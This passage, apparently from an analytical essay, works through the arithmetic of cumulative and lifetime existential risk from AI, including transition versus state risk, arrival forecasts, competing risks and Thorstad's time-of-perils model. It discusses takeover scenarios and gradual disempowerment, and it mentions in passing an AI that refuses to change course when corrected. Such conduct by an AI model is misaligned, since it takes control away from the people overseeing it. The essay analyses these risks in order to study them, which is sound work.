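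Fossil evidence supports the assumption of a roughly constant extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite studies of many groups of species in which the chance of extinction hardly depends on how long a species has existed. *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a blog post that applies survival analysis to humanity, mentions a partial exception in foraminifera, a group of tiny marine organisms whose extinction rate seems to rise with a species' age, from 0.08 per million years for a young species to 0.17 after 40 million years. A rate that takes tens of millions of years to double is effectively constant over the next century or the next thousand years. The natural-risk calculation doesn't strictly need a constant rate, because if the rate has varied, the same limits apply to its average over the whole record.

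One objection is that humans could only ever observe a record of survival, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. In their simplest model, the limits loosen by less than a factor of two, even if that ability is extremely slow to arise. In a very dangerous world, the few species that developed it would mostly have done so early, so they would see a record much shorter than 200,000 years. The limits fail only if the ability takes a nearly fixed amount of time to arise, close to 200,000 years. They consider that implausible, partly because signs of modern behaviour, such as art and advanced tools, appeared at very different times in different places.

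The forum essay's author adds in the comments that the coin-flip calculation is fairly safe for a 100-year forecast when the data cover much more than 100 years. With 2,000 centuries of data, one more safe century hardly changes the estimate.

### Why AI is different

This long record provides no evidence about the risk from AI, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined. AI's hazard has not been constant, since it was zero for nearly all of that time because there was no AI. If humanity had instead faced a 10% risk per century throughout the last 2,000 centuries, its chance of surviving them would have been less than one in 10⁹¹.

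Recent safe years are also weaker evidence about AI than about nuclear war. The world has had nuclear weapons since 1945, and each year without a nuclear war is evidence about roughly the same danger we face next year. The AI systems that worry Carlsmith and Ord are more capable than those of the past. Optimists and pessimists about such systems would both have expected humanity to survive the year 2000, so its survival supports neither view. Safe years with increasingly capable AI count for more, but they are mainly evidence about systems of that capability.

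A commenter on the forum essay therefore warned against extrapolating Ord's total of 1 in 6 for the century. Most of that risk comes from AI, which the commenter called a step risk, a risk that comes from going through a change rather than from each year spent in a dangerous situation. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* represents such a risk as a sudden spike in the hazard. The chance of survival falls by a fixed proportion when the change happens, then declines at whatever rate applies afterwards.

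The hazard may also rise steeply before the change is complete. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of AI regulation, assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if nobody slows down AI development during the takeoff, the period of rapid progress in which AI overtakes the best human experts. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. By the formula above, the risk would be 29% up to that point and, if no catastrophe had happened by then, 65% in those three months. Anyone who estimated a constant monthly rate from the earlier part would badly underestimate the risk in the last three months. These numbers are assumptions chosen to explore policy, not measurements.

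### When the lifetime risk stays below 100%

Since P = 1 − exp(−H), the lifetime risk is below 100% only if the cumulative hazard stays finite over all future time. A constant positive hazard, however small, does not meet this condition because it adds up to infinity over endless time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) bases its economic analysis of technology and survival on this condition. It says, roughly, that humanity has a chance of lasting only if the world eventually gets safer and safer.

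Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, a paper on what it would take for anything from a computer file to a civilisation to last forever, has a neat way to calculate the total when the hazard shrinks by a fixed proportion in every period. If each period's hazard is b times the last one's, the hazard for all time equals

1/(1 − b)

periods at the initial level. Take a hazard that starts at 10% per century and halves each century. Then b is one half, and all of eternity is as dangerous as two centuries at the starting level. The chance of surviving is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the lifetime risk is 19%. In Ord's risk-budget example, where b is 0.9, all of eternity is as dangerous as ten centuries at the starting level.

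With a falling hazard, the remaining lifetime risk also shrinks as humanity survives. In the halving example it is 19% at the start, 10% after one safe century and 5% after two. The risk shrinks here because the world becomes safer, rather than because people learn something, as they do in the two-coin example.

A hazard that falls towards zero can still add up to infinity if it falls too slowly. The table compares four hazards that are all 10% in the first century.

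| Hazard in later centuries | 10 centuries | 1,000 centuries | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 65% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Divided by the number of the century (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 …) | 27% | 55% | 100% |
| Halves each century (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 …) | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Divided by the square of that number (1/4, 1/9, 1/16 …) | 15% | 16% | 16% |

In the second row, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain in theory. But the sum grows so slowly that the risk takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ centuries to reach 99%, which is tens of billions of times the present age of the universe. The 100% therefore has little relevance for anyone who uses "ever" to mean "before the stars burn out". The condition that the total hazard be finite matters in practice when the hazard levels off at a noticeable rate, such as 1% per century. Humanity could then expect to last 100 centuries,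 far fewer than it has already survived, as Ord noted in the 2021 interview.

Eubanks gives an example of how a small constant risk can spoil an otherwise good plan. Suppose someone keeps data on a hard drive that has a 50% chance of failing each year, adds another drive every year, and replaces any that fail as long as one copy survives. If the drives fail independently, the data has about a 29% chance of lasting forever, because the more drives there are, the less likely they are to all fail in the same year. But if there is also a fixed yearly chance that something, such as a giant comet, destroys every drive at once, the chance of lasting forever is zero.

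Humanity is in that position with natural disasters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore ask only whether humanity avoids a catastrophe of its own making. In the futures their model counts as survival, a natural catastrophe still eventually ends human history, but at less than 1 in 870,000 a year, that would probably be very far off.

### Competing risks

One catastrophe can also prevent another. If an engineered pandemic kills everyone in 2080, AI can't cause an existential catastrophe in 2110. Statisticians call these competing risks, and they are common in medical research. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* gives the example of a patient who stops taking a drug because it doesn't work and so can no longer stop because of side effects. Researchers who treat that patient as still at risk will overestimate how many patients stop because of side effects.

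"The risk from AI" could therefore mean two different probabilities. One is the chance of an AI catastrophe in an imaginary world with no other dangers. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes the standard calculation, which ignores competing events, as giving the risk in an imaginary world without them. The other is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by a given date before anything else does. In medical statistics this is the cumulative incidence, which *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* defines as the chance of having had the event by a given time without having had a competing one.

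Suppose AI has a constant hazard a, and all other dangers together have a constant hazard b. If they are independent, the chance that AI strikes first, within T years, is

a/(a + b) × (1 − exp(−(a + b)T))

The second part is the total risk from all causes, and the fraction in front is AI's share of it. Ord's figures for the century come to 10% for AI and 8.7% for everything else combined. Converting both to constant hazards gives these rounded results.

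| Period | AI, if there were no other dangers | AI strikes first | Something else strikes first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 10.0% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 17.8% |
| 1,000 years | 65% | 46% | 40% | 86% |
| No end date | 100% | 54% | 46% | 100% |

The two probabilities are nearly the same over a century, but they differ by 19 percentage points over a thousand years and by 46 with no end date. The near-certainty of an AI catastrophe in the earlier extrapolation of Ord's rate therefore depends on two unrealistic assumptions, that the rate stays constant and that nothing else ends humanity's prospects first.

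Survival chances multiply across dangers as they do across centuries, and *Universal Doomsday* (2013) shows the effect of facing many threats. If we know nothing about a threat and consider every survival rate between 0% and 100% equally likely, our average chance of surviving it is one half. With two independent threats of this kind, the chance is one quarter, and with ten it is 1 in 1,024. The multiplication is sound, but these numbers reflect the starting assumption more than the world, since anyone can lower them by splitting one threat into several.

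Real dangers are not fully independent. If AI made it easier to engineer a pandemic, the two catastrophes would tend to occur in the same futures, and the total risk would be lower than independence would suggest for the same separate figures. AI that remained under human control could also permanently reduce the other hazards. Then b would not be constant either, and AI's share of the lifetime risk would depend on how soon that AI arrived.

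## When the risk is concentrated in a short transition

Many writers expect most of the danger from AI to come during one transition, as AI goes from below human ability to far above it. If they are right, the probability of catastrophe by a given date depends mainly on the chance that the transition has happened by then and the chance that it goes badly. The choice of end date affects the chance that the transition has happened much more than the chance that it goes badly.

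### State risk and transition risk

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasts step risks, which come from going through a change, with state risks, which build up for as long as a situation lasts. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, which explains when one might switch on a superintelligent system, notes that Ord's *The Precipice* calls step risks transition risks.

Asteroids are the usual example of a state risk. If nobody tries to deflect them, the chance of a large impact by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029 because there is another year in which one could hit, as EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* points out. The usual example of a transition risk is the creation of the first superintelligent AI. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) describes the cumulative risk as rising sharply when such a system appears and then levelling off. By then,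 either the catastrophe has happened or a well-behaved superintelligence is preventing others. The arithmetic in this section relies on the levelling off, which is an assumption about the far future.

A medical comparison in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) shows why the end date matters for a risk that builds up over time but not for one concentrated in a short period. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying on any given day, and these chances add up. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once. If the operation is next month, the chance of dying on the operating table is the same over one year as over ten. Without surgery, the chance of dying from the disease is far higher over ten years than over one.

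The EA Forum page suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions, because most of it is human-made. But some human-made risks are state risks. McAleese counts nuclear war as one, since its probability accumulates for as long as the weapons exist.

AI development also involves both state risk and transition risk. Gan assigns the model in use a state hazard for each month it operates, and a separate step hazard for each advance to a stronger model. A slower climb to the same level of ability takes more months, so it adds to the total state hazard but leaves the step hazard unchanged. Treating AI as a pure transition risk is therefore a simplification that works best if the transition is quick. Gan uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats the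 top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Over a fifty-year horizon, a transition that short is close to a single event.

### Multiplying the chance of arrival by the conditional risk

Write A(T) for the probability that the AI that starts the transition has arrived by date T, and c for the conditional risk, the probability that the transition leads to catastrophe. The cumulative risk by T is

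R(T) = A(T) × c − U(T)

where U(T) covers the unresolved cases, in which the AI has arrived by T but the catastrophe comes later. If the outcome is always clear within two years, the unresolved cases at the end of 2070 come only from arrivals in 2069 and 2070, and we can usually ignore them.

The cumulative risk can't exceed c, however distant the end date, because A(T) can't exceed 100%. The lifetime risk is c multiplied by the chance that the transition ever happens. With a constant hazard rate, the cumulative risk can rise above c. Extrapolating Carlsmith's 5% by 2070 at a constant rate gave 9.9% over a century, more than the 7.9% his premises give once APS systems are feasible.

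Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a formula with the same structure:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within a chosen period. p₂ is the chance that this AI, if it arrives, takes over the important decisions, and p₃ is the chance that its goals are then wrong for humanity. p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them when circumstances change. Both terms contain p₁, so dividing the total by p₁ gives the risk conditional on such AI arriving in that period. Growiec and Prettner made up sets of values to show how different outlooks lead to different totals, and three of these sets are useful here.

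| Scenario | Chance that the AI arrives in the period | Conditional risk | p(doom) for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50% | 37.5% | 19% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 100% | 19.5% | 20% |
| "Nothing Ever Changes" | 20% | 1.9% | 0.4% |

The first two scenarios give almost the same p(doom). If we remove the end date and assume that the AI is certain to arrive eventually, the agnostic's figure doubles to 37.5%, while the second scenario's stays at 19.5%. The third scenario's figure, by far the lowest, rises fivefold but is still below 2%. To tell how much a p(doom) figure depends on the end date, readers also need the estimated chance that the AI arrives by then.

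### Three sets of arrival chances

This example uses Carlsmith's 7.9% as the conditional risk. That figure counts only catastrophes by 2070, but we treat it as the full risk and keep it the same for every arrival date. The table combines it with three assumed sets of arrival chances, in which only the 65% by 2070 comes from Carlsmith.

| Arrival by 2070, by 2100 and ever | Risk by 2070 | Risk by 2100 | Lifetime risk |
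|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain timing: 65%, 80%, 95% | 5.1% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Early arrival: 97%, 98%, 99% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Late arrival: 10%, 50%, 95% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 7.5% |

The lifetime risks are nearly equal, but the risks by 2070 differ by almost a factor of ten. With early arrival, moving the end date from 2070 to 2100, or removing it, changes the risk too little to notice in such a rough estimate, but with late arrival, the move to 2100 multiplies the risk by five.

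The end date therefore hardly matters if the transition will almost surely come well before it, and matters most if the transition could fall on either side. Someone who is sure that the transition will come after 2100 would also give similar figures for 2070 and 2100, both near zero, but we could not infer from them the risk that person assigns to a catastrophe ever happening.

We don't need to know the conditional risk to see how much the end date matters. When there are few unresolved cases, the ratio of the risks for two end dates is the ratio of the arrival chances:

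R(2100)/R(2070) = A(2100)/A(2070)

This ratio is 80/65, or 1.23, for the first set, and it would still be 1.23 if the conditional risk were 50%. So an optimist and a pessimist about AI safety can agree on how to convert a 2070 figure into a 2100 figure if they agree on when the AI will arrive. The ratio also limits how much risk can fall after a figure's end date. If there is a 90% chance of arrival by the end date, removing that date can multiply the risk by at most 1/0.9, an increase of about 11%.

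### Are late arrivals as dangerous as early ones?

All this assumes that a transition in 2090 would be as dangerous as one in 2035. There are good reasons to doubt it.

The main reason to expect superintelligence to be safer if it arrives later is that researchers would have had more time to learn how to control it. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. This gives 42% for 2030 and 12% for 2060. The constant rate is a compromise between opposing effects. Researchers may solve the easier problems first, which would slow later progress. But the field is growing, and as superintelligence gets closer, researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system.

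In *A simple model of agi deployment risk*, the risk instead falls by a fixed proportion each year, 10% in the paper's example. At that rate, a risk starting at the same 50% would fall to about 2% after thirty years of progress, compared with 20% on McAleese's straight line. Neither rate comes from data. McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

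AI that arrives later could also be more dangerous. McAleese mentions war and a "hardware overhang", in which computing power accumulates before anyone works out how to build the AI. When someone does, there may be enough hardware to run it at a huge scale immediately. Carlsmith explains that a very rapid rise in AI abilities would leave the world less time to learn from smaller failures and give an AI that is a few months ahead of its competitors a larger advantage.

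If the conditional risk changes with the arrival date, we have to calculate the risk for each period separately and add the results. The next table does this for the three sets of arrival chances. The conditional risk stays at 7.9% for arrivals before 2070. It halves, stays the same or doubles for arrivals between 2070 and 2100, then changes by the same factor again for arrivals after 2100.

| Arrival chances | Lifetime risk if c halves | If c stays the same | If c doubles |
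|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain timing | 6.0% | 7.5% | 12.3% |
| Early arrival | 7.7% | 7.8% | 8.1% |
| Late arrival | 3.3% | 7.5% | 21.3% |

Assuming a fixed conditional risk causes little error if the AI is very likely to arrive before 2070, because there is little chance of a later arrival with a different risk. If the AI arrives late, the assumption can be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction. The ceiling on the lifetime risk is then the average conditional risk over all possible arrival dates, and a figure for 2070 alone is not enough to calculate it.

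### What forecasters now expect

When Ord and Carlsmith published their estimates, the timing of advanced AI was one of the largest uncertainties. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch about a 2016 survey of more than three hundred machine-learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that by 2061 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 10% chance that it would by 2025.

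Forecasts have since shifted to much earlier dates. In August 2022, McAleese reported that the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2041. Growiec and Prettner report a Metaculus median of 2032 as of April 2026, though the two Metaculus questions may have differed. They also list other forecasts, which range from 2027 to 2047. The latest date, from a survey of AI researchers, is 14 years earlier than the one Ord quoted.

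Several people gave dates in the autumn of 2026, most of them earlier still. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expected AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade.

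The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would become better than any human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts are for different milestones, and none marks the exact end of the transition. Legg's "Minimal AGI" is a much lower bar than AI far above human ability, and how long the rest would take is disputed. In a 2014 survey that McAleese cites, the median expert gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty years, whereas the AI Futures Project's full-speed estimate from its own, later starting point is 1.5 years. Legg and Hassabis also lead an AI company, which may affect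 both what they know and what they hope for. Still, the latest median among the autumn's forecasts is thirty years before Carlsmith's end date.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of arrival by 2070 at 97%, as in the early-arrival set. If nothing else changes, Carlsmith's original estimate rises from 5.1% to 7.7%. Ord's rises more, from 10% to 19.4%, because he gave only a 50% chance that the AI would arrive within his hundred years. The fifty years between the two end dates then make hardly any difference. Almost all of the gap between 7.7% and 19.4% comes from different views about how dangerous the transition is, so the arguments about control and alignment are the most relevant to choosing between the estimates.

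Earlier arrival may also raise the conditional risk, and this effect could be larger. On McAleese's straight line, moving the arrival from 2060 to 2030 multiplies the conditional risk by three and a half. Carlsmith and Ord both assumed that people would have decades to work on the problem. By that reasoning, 7.7% and 19.4% are too low for someone who expects the transition around 2030. However, Gan cites Dario Amodei's argument that current models now help safety researchers achieve much more in the same time. A year of research in 2027 might then achieve as much as several of the years that Carlsmith and Ord had in mind. Shorter timelines seem more likely than not to raise the conditional risk, but there is no good basis for saying by how much.

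The dates that matter most have also changed. The next table keeps the conditional risk at 7.9% and compares a reader who finds the short forecasts convincing with one whose views are closer to Erdil's. The arrival chances are illustrative, and the 2070 figure in the second row is a guess, not Erdil's own estimate.

| Arrival by 2030, by 2040 and by 2070 | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2040 | Risk by 2070 |
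|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline: 60%, 90%, 97% | 4.7% | 7.1% | 7.7% |
| Longer timeline: 20%, 50%, 90% | 1.6% | 4.0% | 7.1% |

The two readers' estimates differ by a factor of three for 2030 but hardly at all for 2070. In 2021, someone could reasonably ask whether an estimate for 2070 left out much of the risk from AI. That question now applies to estimates for 2030 or 2040.

The same reasoning applies to Evan Hubinger's statement that there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. If the transition has an 80% chance of coming in that decade, the statement implies a conditional risk of more than 12.5%. If the chance is only 40%, it implies a conditional risk of more than 25%, and Hubinger's lifetime figure should be well above 10%.

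### If the danger builds up over decades

The main objection to this model is that an AI catastrophe may not come from a short transition. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. On the decisive hypothesis, catastrophe comes as an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh finds this view in Ord, who describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over time, until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

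Kasirzadeh uses a story set in 2040 to illustrate how AI harms could add up to a catastrophe. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through networked mirrors and refrigerators, and use large numbers of hijacked devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these harms would end civilisation on its own, but each makes the others harder to repair. Kasirzadeh compares the last stage to a glass shattering under increasing pressure.

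Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that doesn't need a final shock. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of US economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does most of the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to those that don't.

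People might not notice for a long time that they are being disempowered, since the economy could be growing rapidly. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford land, energy or food. They count both as a loss of humanity's potential if permanent. Neither requires a sudden jump in AI's abilities, or AI systems that plan together to seize power.

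One reply is that this process still can't happen until the AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires machines that outcompete people in almost every role in society, so the formula still applies, with a longer delay between arrival and catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner's formula already allows for this process, because it includes people handing over decisions under competitive pressure as one way AI takes over. Bostrom models the launch of superintelligence as a single event, but he accepts that it may really be a gradual process of many deployments and expects the main trade-offs to be similar in that case.

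The delay may also be shorter than it looks. If a catastrophe is dated from the point of no return, as Ord holds, it occurs when people lose the ability to take back control. That could happen within a few years of the AI's arrival, even if the consequences take a century to appear. It could also happen late. Kulveit and colleagues point out that past regimes eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they depended on people. As long as some of that dependence remains, people may still be able to reverse the process.

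*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while humans gradually lose power. The assumption is also a problem for the idea of a slow catastrophe, because if progress continues for decades, AI will probably far exceed human ability long before that loss of power is complete. A sudden takeover might then come first, or a well-behaved superintelligence might help people repair the damage.

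These replies are fairly strong against gradual disempowerment as an objection to the formula, but weaker against Kasirzadeh, whose argument doesn't require general or superhuman AI. If today's chatbots, surveillance tools and automated trading systems already add to the danger, the risk has already begun and behaves more like a state risk that gets worse every year. But Kasirzadeh's diagram of the two hypotheses has no units on its time axis, so it doesn't show how fast the risk grows.

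### How a slow build-up changes the example

We can represent gradual disempowerment by adding a fixed delay between the AI's arrival and the point of no return. If the delay is thirty years, a catastrophe by 2070 requires the AI to arrive by 2040. The table uses the earlier short timeline and also assumes a 94% chance of arrival by 2050, 98% by 2100 and 99% ever. The conditional risk is still 7.9%.

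| Delay after arrival | Risk by 2040 | Risk by 2070 | Risk by 2100 | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| 30 years | 0% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| 50 years | 0% | 0% | 7.4% | 7.8% |

The delay doesn't change the lifetime risk, but it can push all of that risk past the end date. If the delay is fifty years, an estimate that ends in 2070 includes none of the risk, even if the AI is nearly certain to arrive by 2040, because a catastrophe by 2070 would have required the AI to exist by 2020. The unresolved cases, which we could ignore for a two-year transition, are then the entire risk. For a slow catastrophe, the end date has to come well after the AI's arrival plus the delay.

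A mixture of fast and slow catastrophes is more realistic. Carlsmith's figure covers only AI that seeks power, so gradual disempowerment would mostly add to it. Suppose a transition without a sudden catastrophe still has a 5% chance of leading to gradual disempowerment fifty years after the AI arrives. On the short timeline, the risk by 2070 is still 7.7%, but the risk by 2100 rises to 12.1% and the lifetime risk to 12.4%. The 2070 figure therefore includes nearly all of the risk of sudden takeover but none of the risk of gradual disempowerment.

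The second term in Growiec and Prettner's formula also allows for delay. It covers AI whose goals suit humanity at first but later lead to disaster, for instance because side effects of rapid growth prove deadly and the AI refuses to change course. This term accounts for a third of the total risk in the "Radically Agnostic" scenario, and an estimate that stops soon after the AI takes over would leave out most of that third.

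Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, the hazard is already rising. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate was zero in 2026 and rises by 0.005 percentage points every year. The cumulative hazard then grows with the square of the time elapsed, and the risk is 0.5% by 2040, 4.7% by 2070 and 12.8% by 2100. Moving the end date from 2070 to 2100 nearly triples the risk, even though the hazard rises at the same rate throughout. The risk in this example also keeps rising toward 100% unless something eventually brings the hazard back down.

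## What a figure for "ever" assumes about the far future

A lifetime figure covers everything that could still happen to humanity, including events thousands or millions of years away. Anyone who puts the lifetime risk from AI at 10% is therefore also making a claim about the far future, often without meaning to. Write R for the risk up to the end of the transition, and L for the risk in all later time if humanity gets through. The lifetime risk is then

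1 − (1 − R)(1 − L)

The lifetime figures near 8% in the transition examples assumed that L is zero. The next table keeps R at 8% and changes L.

| Risk after the transition (L) | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 100% |

Someone who gives a low lifetime figure needs a reason to think L is small, unless they expect some other disaster to come first.

### Setting limits on "ever"

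Humanity will end some day whatever happens, so a question about whether it will "ever" end needs limits on which endings count. The obvious limits are that the end is premature, that AI causes it, and that it happens against people's will, but all three are harder to apply than they look.

Whether humanity's end is premature depends on how long humanity could otherwise have lasted. Ord gave the Future of Life Institute several possible answers. A typical species lasts about a million years. The Earth should stay habitable for complex life for another 500 million to a billion years, or about 7 billion if people shade it from the brightening sun. Some stars will still be burning in 10 trillion years. If AI ended humanity two million years from now, that would be late for a species but very early compared with the life of the stars. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe doesn't require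 choosing a lifespan, because it depends only on whether the event destroys humanity's remaining potential.

The cause of a catastrophe also becomes harder to identify as the horizon gets longer. If AI systems run the economy, the laboratories and the armies in a thousand years, almost any disaster will involve them. A war between two states that both rely on AI generals could count as an AI catastrophe or as an ordinary war.

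The limit about people's will is the most difficult. The table applies three possible questions to some hard cases.

| Case | Are humans extinct? | Is it an existential catastrophe, as Ord defines it? | Is it against people's will? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over several centuries, people choose to have digital successors instead of children, and the successors flourish | Yes | No | No |
| People make the same choice, but the successors turn out to have no experiences at all | Yes | Yes, if a future without experience has little value | Unclear, since people chose it under a false belief |
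| AI systems seize control in the year 3000 and keep humans as comfortable dependants | No | Yes, if the loss is permanent | Yes |
| Competition forces people to hand over one decision after another, though hardly anyone wants the result | Perhaps | Yes, if the loss is permanent and the future is much worse for it | Mostly |

Ord told the Future of Life Institute that humanity will probably develop into something else if it lasts long enough. He compared a good change of this kind to a caterpillar becoming a butterfly, but he would count it as an existential catastrophe if people chose successors whose existence had very little value. A forecaster who excludes everything people agree to will therefore get a lower number than one who follows Ord. The gap could be large over a long horizon, because people have much more time to make such choices.

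The loss of control in the year 3000 clearly belongs in a lifetime figure, but hardly any published argument about AI risk covers it in much depth. Carlsmith's premises concern what people will be able to build by 2070 and how hard it will be to make safe, not whether AI systems that have served people well for nine centuries will go on doing so. I suspect most people who give a figure without an end date mean only the probability that the arrival of advanced AI goes badly. A forecaster who means this can say so, and the question then no longer depends on L.

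### The time of perils

The usual reason for thinking that L is small is the time of perils hypothesis. In the version that *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) gives, existential risk stays high for several centuries and then drops to a low level if humanity survives. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, whom the paper quotes. Sagan imagined that on many planets, intelligent creatures discover science and suddenly gain the power to change or destroy their world. Some civilisations limit what anyone may do with this power and survive the dangerous period, while others perish.

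Ord calls the safe condition that follows existential security. *What is existential security* quotes his description of it as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Reaching it is the first of three phases in Ord's proposed strategy for humanity. The second is a "Long Reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and the third is to bring that future about. He divides the first phase into preserving humanity's potential, by dealing with the dangers of the next few decades, and protecting it, by building lasting safeguards.

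Security in this sense allows some remaining risk, but the hazard has to fall fast enough, or to a low enough level, for the total over all future time to stay small. Ord gives two reasons why this might not require every generation to work harder than the one before. Some achievements, such as a better understanding of the risks or an institution that manages them, reduce the danger for many later centuries. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover, so new risks would eventually stop appearing.

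### Thorstad's Simple Model

David Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that people who believe existential risk is high rely on the time of perils hypothesis far more than they realise. His argument starts from what he calls the Simple Model, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It makes three assumptions:

- Every century of human existence has the same value, v.
- Every century carries the same existential risk, r.
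- Every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − r)², and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives to the end of it, the expected value of the whole future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

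Suppose that people now reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low. Halving a risk of 20% adds ten percentage points to the chance of keeping a future worth five centuries, while halving a risk of 2% adds one point to the chance of keeping a future worth fifty. Either way, the gain is worth half a century of human life. Even eliminating this century's risk altogether would gain only one century, because the catastrophe would probably come a few centuries later anyway.

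This conclusion surprises many people, since a greater danger normally gives us more reason to act. Comparing cuts of equal size in percentage points doesn't help the pessimist either. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point gains 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%.

Thorstad tries several changes to the model on the pessimist's behalf. One makes later centuries more valuable than ours, as they might be if more people were alive and lived better. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains 49,950v if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 4.5v if it is 20%, because humanity is unlikely to survive to the later, more valuable centuries at that level of risk.

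Another change is to assume that people today can reduce the risk in every future century at once. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by 10% in every century gains five ninths of v. Cutting it by 90% gains 45v, which is modest given that every future century would be ten times safer.

Thorstad measures value rather than probability, but assuming constant risk also distorts a lifetime probability, by pushing it to 100%.

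### What changes if the danger soon passes

The result is very different if the high risk lasts for only N centuries and then drops to a much lower rate, s. A future that has reached safety is worth v(1 − s)/s, which is large when s is small. To benefit from it, humanity has to survive this century and the N − 1 dangerous centuries that follow. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f then gains about

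f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

plus a small amount, never more than fv, for the dangerous centuries themselves. With f at 10%, r at 20%, two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01% per century, this comes to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or 160v. Thorstad calculates the gain from the same 10% cut for other combinations.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
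| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

The gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. A drop from 20% to 1% per century wouldn't be nearly enough. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries at 20% risk per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving it, so the lower risk afterwards hardly matters.

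A short dangerous period also reverses the effect of pessimism, so that a higher present risk makes reducing it more valuable. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, the 10% cut gains 160v if the present risk is 20% but only about 20v if it is 2%. If all the danger falls in one century, the gain is exactly proportional to the risk. Someone who thinks of AI as a single transition is assuming something close to this last case, and can consistently believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is extremely valuable. Thorstad's result is therefore a challenge for people who expect high risk to continue, though people who expect it to end have to defend that expectation.

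### Cumulative risk as a target

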